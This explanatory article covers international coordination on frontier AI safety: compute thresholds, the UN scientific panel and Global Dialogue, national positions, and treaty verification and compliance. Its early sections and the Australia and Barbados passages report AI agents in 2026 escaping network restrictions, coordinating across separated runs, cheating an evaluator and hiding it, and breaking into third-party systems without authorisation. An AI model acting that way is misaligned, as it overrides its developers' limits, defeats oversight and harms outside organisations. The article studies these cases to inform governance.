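# International coordination on frontier AI safety with and without a global body, and what a UN monitoring agency would require

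## What would a global body for frontier AI do, and what exists today?

International coordination on frontier AI safety is the attempt by states and companies to limit, across borders, the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models. The dangers range from AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons to AI that its operators can no longer direct or stop. Some governments have passed national laws on AI, and many meet in international forums. They disagree on whether these laws and meetings are enough or whether the world needs a global body, meaning a standing international organisation, inside or outside the United Nations, that is open to all states and has a mandate over AI.

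### Compute and the traces it leaves

A developer trains a frontier model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text, code, images and other data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Compute is the computing power needed to train the model and later to run it. People measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips. The usual unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, an AI processor designed by the American company Nvidia.

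An example gives a sense of the scale. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running for 100 days, would then perform

100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a prohibition.

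Compute also interests regulators because much of it is hard to hide. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in the example need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about what 60,000 American homes use on average. Such a site needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, heavy cooling equipment, and buildings that a satellite can photograph. The chips are also easier to trace commercially because so few firms can make them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported in July that one firm holds 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. It named ASML in Europe for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia for making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia for designing AI chips.

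A finished model leaves far fewer traces than training does, because it is a file, and a copy can run on a small fraction of the chips used to train it. If the developer releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and the developer cannot see how people use it or stop them from misusing it. Hardware controls are therefore most effective before and during training.

### Why one state's rules may not protect it

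The case that UN experts now cite most prominently involved AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human direction, using whatever software tools they have. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around the restrictions on their network access. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of those of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

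According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News report on the brief, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents. The agents also gained internet and administrator access without authorisation.

Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so American law could reach both the source and the target of this intrusion. The argument about borders extrapolates from this case, but only slightly, because nothing in the method depended on where the victim was. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in Kenya, the Kenyan government could have set rules for the hospital and for AI products sold in Kenya, but it would have had no authority over a test environment run by an American company. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control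 Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, draws the same inference. It says that a failure that starts in one place could reach other countries, so keeping AI safe may now be a security problem that states share, and not only a question of how companies run themselves. The brief adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

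Observers disagree about how alarming the case is. The panel held that three conditions for losing control of an AI system were all present: a goal at odds with what its makers intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, and it granted that the immediate lesson concerns neglected cybersecurity basics. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think this mundane lesson is the main one. They argue that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and sidelined well-tried rules on corporate liability. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, faults both the cybersecurity practices of frontier developers and the regulatory structures overseeing AI.

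Whether the root cause was a misaligned agent or a badly secured network matters a great deal for what OpenAI should change. It matters less for governments outside the United States, because in either case the fix had to happen inside OpenAI, and only the company and the American authorities could bring it about.

Most governments could not judge such a fix anyway. The panel's July report found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Even government experts with that expertise mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

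### Five jobs for an international body

People who call for "an international body for AI" can mean very different things. Such a body could do five distinct jobs, which would require very different things of the states that would have to agree to them.

| Job | What the body would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Gather and weigh the evidence on what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries | Experts, and access to research |
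| Set standards | Write common rules, such as a compute threshold or a method for testing models | Agreement on a text, and national laws that apply it |
| Monitor and verify | Collect information on what states and developers are doing, and judge from it whether a party is keeping an agreed rule | Reports from states, and probably a right to send inspectors |
| Enforce | Act against a party that has broken a rule | Something to impose or withhold, such as sanctions or access to chips |
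| Share benefits | Help states without frontier developers to obtain models, chips and skills | Money, and suppliers who will take part |

Suppose states agreed that nobody may start a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP without outside safety tests. Scientists would have to assess whether training above that threshold is dangerous, and revise the threshold as training methods improve. Somebody would also have to define what counts as a test, so that inspectors had a standard to check against. Inspectors could then compare a state's declared chips with its data centres' electricity use, but only if the state let them in; otherwise, other states would have to trust it to comply. The inspectors' findings would change little unless violators faced consequences.

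Unlike the other functions, sharing benefits does not directly reduce risk, but access to the technology gives states a reason to join and stay. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting limits on frontier training, but it also sees little gain from doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, also helps its members with civilian nuclear technology.

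The five jobs need not sit in one organisation. A government can want a UN scientific panel and reject UN inspectors without contradicting itself.

### What the UN has now

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI governance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August. The resolution followed from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the Assembly had adopted a year earlier.

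The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. Its task is to synthesise existing research into one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and to write thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and its findings do not need UN approval.

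The earlier consensus ended when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States requested a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel includes two Americans, despite US opposition, and two Chinese members.

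The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation and share practices. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance by countries was close to universal, though counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

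One co-chair, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had hoped that Geneva would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", in words that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published beforehand. San Francisco is where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. Geneva produced a summary written by its two co-chairs, which is all that the founding resolution had asked of it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

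- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to convene.

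Frontier models, loss of control and inspection do not appear among them. EJIL: Talk! found the same gap in the national statements, which contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. States differed even on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked explicitly but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, left out. The recurring theme was access to the technology.

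The UN today does the first of the five jobs and only discusses the last. The resolution gives neither body a right to demand information from a company or a state, enter a data centre, issue binding rules, or penalise anyone. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, drew on what the two companies had disclosed, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and published research. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing, the panel could not have compelled it to. The UN itself describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory" in UNRIC's *AI explained*.

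The Assembly also limited both bodies to the non-military domain, although the same chips can train a model for an army or a bank, and an inspector looking at a data centre from outside could not tell which. It told the Secretary-General to support them with existing resources and voluntary donations, and it may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session. The Dialogue will meet again before then, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These non-binding understandings would feed into the review.

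### Two states hold most of the compute

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, but most of the world's known large-scale AI computing power is in two countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July that 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15 per cent was in China, and 10 per cent was in all other countries together. The same two countries led in producing models, though by a smaller margin. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms made 91 per cent of all these models.

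The compute figures cover only clusters known to outsiders, so they would miss a secret one. They also count capacity by where the machines are located. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026) reported that the United States "controls" three-quarters of the capacity, but control differs from location because American firms own data centres abroad and foreign firms rent capacity in America.

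Even as rough numbers, these shares set hard limits on any agreement. If every state except the United States joined a treaty on frontier training, it would cover a quarter of the counted capacity. A treaty without only China would cover 85 per cent, but that would not be enough if the capacity left outside could support a training run above the treaty's compute threshold, and the record of China's developers suggests that its capacity can support frontier-scale work. An agreement that included both countries would cover at least 90 per cent. The Netherlands and Taiwan have influence over future chips, because neither the United States nor China could easily expand its capacity without ASML and TSMC, but most existing chips are already in those two leading countries.

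The United States and China have so far treated the UN's modest bodies differently. In the February debate, the United States told the UN to stick to its "core missions" and leave strategic technologies alone. China voted for the panel and urged it to make capacity-building in developing countries a core issue.

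## Who wants a UN body to oversee AI, who opposes it, and on what grounds?

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, is the best-known supporter of UN oversight, but he now asks for less than he did three years ago. In June 2023 he told reporters that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though he added that only member states could create one. A month later the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, held its first meeting on AI. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said states must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway horse", while the United States warned about censorship and repression. An advisory body that Guterres convened published a report in 2024 recommending a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly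 later created. The report left an agency for later, in case the risks grew.

Guterres tried again on 23 November 2026, five weeks before the end of his term, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he called on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would contain shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries to carry these out. He wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If states met that deadline, they would have a text during the 2027–28 session, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital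 Compact.

This is a request for standards, some monitoring and some sharing of benefits, without enforcement, and it doesn't specify which organisation would do the overseeing. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and that companies must also be held accountable. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he argued that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because their makers were held accountable for them.

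His underlying argument is more about power than technology. He said in Bridgetown that power used to shift between countries but is now moving from states to a few companies and people. He conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for this. He still thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world. He noted that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

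### States that bear risks they cannot control

In 2026, the Australian government experienced the consequences of depending on another country's developers. Its prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The News International reported alongside *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) that Australia heard of the intrusion only months after it happened. Australia is a rich American ally with its own cyber agency, and a poorer state might not have heard at all.

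Countries can also be dependent on others for access to AI. In June the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later it authorised a release to about a hundred American institutions. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, cites this episode in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* to argue that a single national administration now decides which populations receive the technology. American and British government institutes also test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He would start small, with a UN evaluation unit that gets the same access developers already give those institutes.

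Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that if a frontier developer's agent hacked a bank in Barbados, the developer should have to pay. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, and she would make both rules a condition of sale. Barbados could write them into its own law, but it has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company might stop selling there. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a way to address that weakness. Companies would have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration signed by 18 heads of state and government, before they gain access to markets.

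However, a kill switch would not have stopped the intrusions of 2026, because those agents came out of the developers' own test environments and the victims did not need to be customers. In addition to the OpenAI cases, Anthropic has reported four in which its Claude models reached real third-party systems during similar tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). To reduce that danger, Barbados would need some influence over tests in other countries.

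Not every state in this position wants strict rules, and many governments care at least as much about getting AI as about restraining it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it must not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, but also warned against over-regulation. According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

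### China, France, Britain and Russia

Chinese officials present global governance as a matter of fairness, arguing that rules written by a few rich countries will suit those countries. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council in September against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International. He also asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

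China has wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance since at least July 2025, when it set out that position in a government plan. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the plan and a speech two months later in which a vice foreign minister condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to American controls on chip exports. CSIS considers China's support strategic because UN rules would dilute American influence and backing them wins China friends among developing countries. That motive does not refute China's argument, since a policy can be both self-serving and fair. But China does not offer foreign inspectors access to its data centres in any of these statements, and Accascina sees little willingness in either China or the United States to open its laboratories. China has also promoted its own AI organisation.

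France called the September meeting, the Security Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in an essay that Puel (2026) presented in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems although both companies had promised better security, and Barrot thinks it naive to assume that governments know of every incident. France's legal argument is that the Council's responsibility for peace and security covers AI because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Barrot expects international regulation to take time but considers it irreversible.

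Britain also wants a single set of global standards, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, plans to pursue them through the G20, a forum of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*). Russia's position leaves very little room for an inspectorate. Its delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language dispatch).

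### The American case against

The United States has only recently begun to flatly reject global governance of AI. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed international AI principles under President Trump's first administration and led a General Assembly resolution on AI under President Biden. In New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

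AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports Kratsios's reasons. He argues that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He also argues that policy built around speculative risks isolates developing countries from the AI economy and entrenches the dominant companies, presumably because they can best afford compliance. His most serious objection is that institutions created in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control", which is itself an argument about catastrophic risk, though he fears a different catastrophe from the one that worries Guterres.

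Other American officials also cite competition with China. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The administration's AI plan also objects to growing Chinese influence in international bodies. Officials offer other countries access to the technology through partnership with American firms. In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), the State Department official Jacob Helberg calls this "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should aim to contribute to the next breakthrough with trusted partners and need not control every layer of its own technology. More than 20 countries support the American declaration along these lines.

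Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. He said discussion at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as isolated on this issue. Even if they are, other governments cannot simply outvote them, because three-quarters of the counted computing power is on American territory. The administration does accept some coordination and has agreed a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

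### What the developers and Bengio asked for

The American companies at the centre of the dispute disagree with their government. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would work on safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Including both countries makes sense if the aim is to cover the computing power, since they have at least 90 per cent of the known total. But the White House objects to a global structure, and Chinese officials object to American control and to rich countries' clubs.

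Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the more specific requests that four outside speakers made at the Security Council in September.

| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
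| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; systems that let states verify commitments; common tests and incident notification |
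| Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of complete records of what an agent did, and wider use of open-source AI |

All four supported incident reporting. Amodei went furthest towards verification, and Bengio also called for the licensing of frontier AI. In Xinhua's account, none of them asked for a UN inspectorate. Governments could do all of this through the UN, through the G20 or in a smaller group.

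People disagree about how seriously to take the companies' requests. Bengio acknowledged that many people see the warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after they called for slower development. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complains that technology companies ask governments to band together but have not taken a meaningful part in UN discussions of AI.

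Bengio also rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to keep going. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that they can slow down if they choose. Altman partly agreed, telling the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked in a race and had slowed down before. If companies can slow down on their own, part of the problem can be solved without a treaty. Amodei answered that the risks are bigger than any one company, whatever Anthropic does. The best reason for common rules remains that one careful developer does not protect anybody from a careless one.

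### Who decides, and who would believe the inspectors

UN officials most often argue from legitimacy, saying that people everywhere should have a say in frontier AI because they will live with its consequences. US officials reply that legitimacy comes from voters. The General Assembly gives a dictatorship the same vote as a democracy, and Barbados the same vote as India. Altman told the Council that decisions about AI should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone" but to governments accountable to the people they serve, a statement that both Guterres and Kratsios could cite in support of their positions.

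The argument supports giving every state a voice, which the Global Dialogue already does, and perhaps a right to know about incidents that affect it. It doesn't show that the UN should run inspections, because a body that represents every state can still be bad at checking data centres.

Neutrality is a better argument for an inspectorate. If American officials announced that a Chinese company had exceeded an agreed compute threshold, Chinese officials would dismiss the finding, and most other governments would have no means of judging who was right. An international staff could give those governments a finding that came from neither rival. Sceptics can answer that international inspectors have nationalities too, and that the agency's governing board would consist of states with their own interests. The rivals may also not need a neutral party. Under the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold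 War, American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's bases without any UN agency.

A neutral verifier matters most to third countries. Accascina's comparison with the IAEA supports this view, perhaps more than he intends. The IAEA reassures states that could never verify compliance themselves, but it mainly polices countries without nuclear weapons and was never responsible for policing the American and Soviet arsenals. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to start with the two strongest powers.

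### Speed and the veto

The UN's record supports the complaint that it is slow. Guterres raised the idea of an agency in June 2023. Three years later, the UN had a scientific panel that can only publish reports, and the panel's first report, in July 2026, was preliminary. Developers, by comparison, release new frontier models every few months.

Supporters can fairly reply that an institution that takes years to found may still work quickly afterwards. A treaty could let technical staff revise a compute threshold without new negotiations between states. UN organs can also move quickly when a member pushes, as when the Security Council met ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. And Oweke points out that states may introduce resolutions in the General Assembly without waiting for the review in 2027 or 2028. Still, the founding of the IAEA, which Accascina cites as an encouraging precedent,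 took four years, from 1953 to 1957. That is a long time in this field, and anyone who expects the worst dangers before 2030 has reason to want something sooner, even if it is cruder.

A more familiar objection is the Security Council veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a resolution, so the Council could never punish the United States or China, the two states that matter most, for breaking a rule on AI. The veto rules out this form of enforcement but not monitoring, because states could found an agency by treaty, with its own governing board, and it could publish its inspectors' findings without the Council's approval.

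But the two governments could also refuse to join, and no reform of the Council's veto would prevent that, so in practice the problem is getting them to participate. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the US government and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

### Secrets, autocracies and a powerful monitor

Inspectors inside a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are and what the armed forces run there. They might even copy a model's weights, which are the product of an enormous investment. The leading country has the most to lose, so this objection is strongest in the United States. American developers already let British officials test their models, but they and their government would resist an international staff that includes nationals of rival states. The reply is that inspectors may not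 need the secrets, because counting chips and measuring electricity use reveals a good deal about the size of a training run and nothing about the code. The argument depends largely on the technical question of whether such measurements are enough to verify compliance with a rule.

The American worry about authoritarian influence is also reasonable. Governments that censor their citizens could use a UN body on "AI safety" to make censorship an international standard. The Biden administration raised the danger of AI-enabled repression at the Council's first meeting in 2023, so the concern is bipartisan. CSIS, which is sympathetic to the Global Dialogue, also asks how non-democratic states may influence a process that puts sovereignty first.

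Staying away is an odd remedy, though, because CSIS expects China to fill the space that the United States leaves. Any agreement that restrains Chinese developers also has to include their government. A narrow mandate would be better protection, since an agency that counts chips and investigates intrusions would have few opportunities to decide what people may read.

The fear of "tyrannical control" is hardest to answer if an agency could license or forbid every large training run on Earth. Whoever captured the agency could stop all competitors and exempt a favoured developer, and nobody could avoid its control by moving abroad. Legal safeguards would reduce that danger but not remove it.

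A body that only inspects and reports would hold far less power, and the framework Guterres has described so far includes no authority to stop anyone. The other side also fears concentrated power, but as a result of the present course. Guterres, Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Delangue all warned in 2026 against leaving control of AI to a few companies or countries. Kratsios's argument leaves out the power that unmonitored developers and their host governments would accumulate, which a fair comparison would weigh against the power of a new monitor.

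### Weak rules as the price of universal membership

Nearly 200 governments agree on very little, and what they agree on tends to be vague. CSIS describes the resolution behind the UN's two AI bodies as a "minimum common denominator". The first Global Dialogue is another example, since its areas of convergence did not include frontier models.

Amodei's proposal would get around the problem by setting one strict rule on a subject where even rivals agree, such as biological weapons. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argues in Stokel-Walker's article that states should govern AI nationally wherever they can and leave to the UN the problems that cross borders, such as detecting incidents and sharing information about them. Britain's G20 plan and OpenAI's proposal would start with a smaller group, which could agree on stricter rules and admit others later.

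Chinese officials object that small groups turn into "a game of the club of wealthy nations". States outside these groups would have to follow standards they had no part in writing, and some might refuse.

This trade-off is less severe than it looks, because a rule on frontier training depends mainly on the United States, China and a few chip-making states. Other states would gain information, assurance and a say from membership. A small group could therefore negotiate the limits while a universal body received the inspectors' findings and the incident reports. That arrangement would satisfy neither Mottley, who wants a share of control, nor Kratsios, who would see it as the drift he warned against. But it would keep the least willing of 193 governments from determining how strict the rules are.

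### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Bengio told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", while Kratsios in 2025 called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Incident reports and tests of new models will gradually show which of them, if either, is right. Experiments can establish whether an inspector can check a data centre without learning its secrets, and economists can study whether safety rules entrench large companies. Only a serious offer would reveal whether China would accept inspectors, and the present American government does not want to make one.

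More evidence would not settle other disputes. Governments disagree about whether the right to control a technology belongs only to the country whose people built it or also to countries that will suffer its consequences, and about whether an autocracy's vote should count as much as a democracy's. Leaders also weigh losses differently. Trump treats slower growth as the main danger, while Guterres holds that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

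Technical findings could remove some of the arguments for and against a UN body, but not all of them. If engineers proved that inspectors could verify a training limit without seeing any code, the objection about secrets would disappear and some in Washington might change their minds, but Trump would still refuse to slow down while the United States is ahead. If the scientific panel found the risk of losing control to be negligible, Bengio would lose his main argument for licensing, but Mottley would still want to know who pays when an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

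## Why would rival states keep an agreement that nobody above them enforces?

The United States and China can each veto any punishment by the Security Council, so an AI agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government would have to expect to be worse off if it broke the agreement. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained how this can work in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), where "anarchy" means that states have no common government above them. In their account, cooperation depends on how far the states' interests overlap, how much they care about their future dealings, and how many of them there are. Reciprocity sustains cooperation because a government that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating in return.

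### A race between two states

Suppose two states promise not to train models above a compute threshold. Every three months, each state either restrains itself or races by secretly training above the threshold. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 5 | 1 |

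If the two states faced this choice only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. It would get 5 instead of 3 if the other kept the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if the other raced. Both would therefore race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can rescue the agreement. Let d, the discount factor, be the value that a government puts on a payoff one quarter from now, as a fraction of the same payoff today. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that the contest will soon be over. If both states restrain themselves for ever, each gets

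3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

Suppose one state cheats, and its rival notices after one quarter and races from then on. The cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later quarter, which is worth 5 + d / (1 − d) in total. Restraint is worth at least as much if d is 0.5 or more, so even quite impatient governments would keep the agreement.

If the rival needs four quarters to notice, the cheater collects 5 four times before its payoff falls to 1. Restraint then holds only if d⁴ is at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.84. A rival that notices within three quarters would deter a government whose d is 0.8, but one that takes a full year would not.

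Detection may also be a matter of luck. If the rival has a chance p of noticing in any given quarter, cheating does not pay as long as

p ≥ (1 − d) / d.

When d is 0.9, p needs to be only about 0.11. At that rate, cheating would continue for nine quarters on average before the rival noticed. The honest state would get nothing during that time, so a defence ministry worried that its rival might misjudge the odds would want a much higher p.

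### Information without a global body

The payoffs and the punishment stayed the same in these calculations. Changing only the rival's information was enough to decide whether the agreement held. It makes no difference to a government thinking of cheating whether a satellite, a spy, a whistleblower or a UN inspector would expose it.

During the Cold War, the superpowers relied on their own information to check each other's compliance. Chayes and Chayes (1993) recount in *On Compliance* that SALT I, an American-Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles, banned deliberate concealment from "national technical means", chiefly each side's satellites. The United States nevertheless put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work. The two governments settled the matter between themselves in the next treaty, SALT II, which banned such shelters.

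*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing, and suggests that a state may be able to use it unilaterally. Combining independent sources of intelligence makes detection more likely. If satellites, informants and intercepted messages each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in a given quarter, together they would have a 14 per cent chance, enough to deter a government whose d is 0.9. These rates are invented, and how well anyone could detect forbidden training in practice is a technical question.

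Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find it hard to check a state's intelligence. A government that accuses its rival using secret evidence may convince nobody else. That matters little if the government plans to respond by racing, but it matters a great deal if it wants chip-making states to cut off the rival's supplies.

### Does a good compliance record prove anything?

Chayes and Chayes doubt that governments make calculations like these very often. Reconsidering every commitment takes time, so officials mostly follow a rule once it exists. They usually helped shape the treaty to suit their country, and they feel bound by it. Chayes and Chayes cite Keohane's survey of two centuries of American foreign relations, which found only forty theoretically interesting cases where there was a serious question about whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. They concede that nobody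 can prove that states generally tend to comply, but adopt this as a working assumption.

"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) attributes most apparent treaty breaches to vague wording, to governments' inability to do what they promised, or to the time that large changes take. An AI treaty would be prone to all three problems. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP includes failed runs, or the computing that generates training data. In the 1980s a special unit of the US Defense Department certified that American tests complied with the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, by applying classified rules that Soviet lawyers had not seen. Other countries would not be reassured if an AI developer certified its own training runs in that way.

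Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that some violations are deliberate, and their clearest example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, pointing outward, but this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The two governments argued about it for years, until Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States did not seriously pursue withdrawal from the treaty during the dispute, but it put pressure on Moscow by linking progress on future arms agreements to a solution.

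Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but argue that this need not show much cooperation, because states choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to see broken. Similarly, a school orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

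In their own model, two countries would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Longer threats support deeper cuts, but even a threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of only 37.19 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

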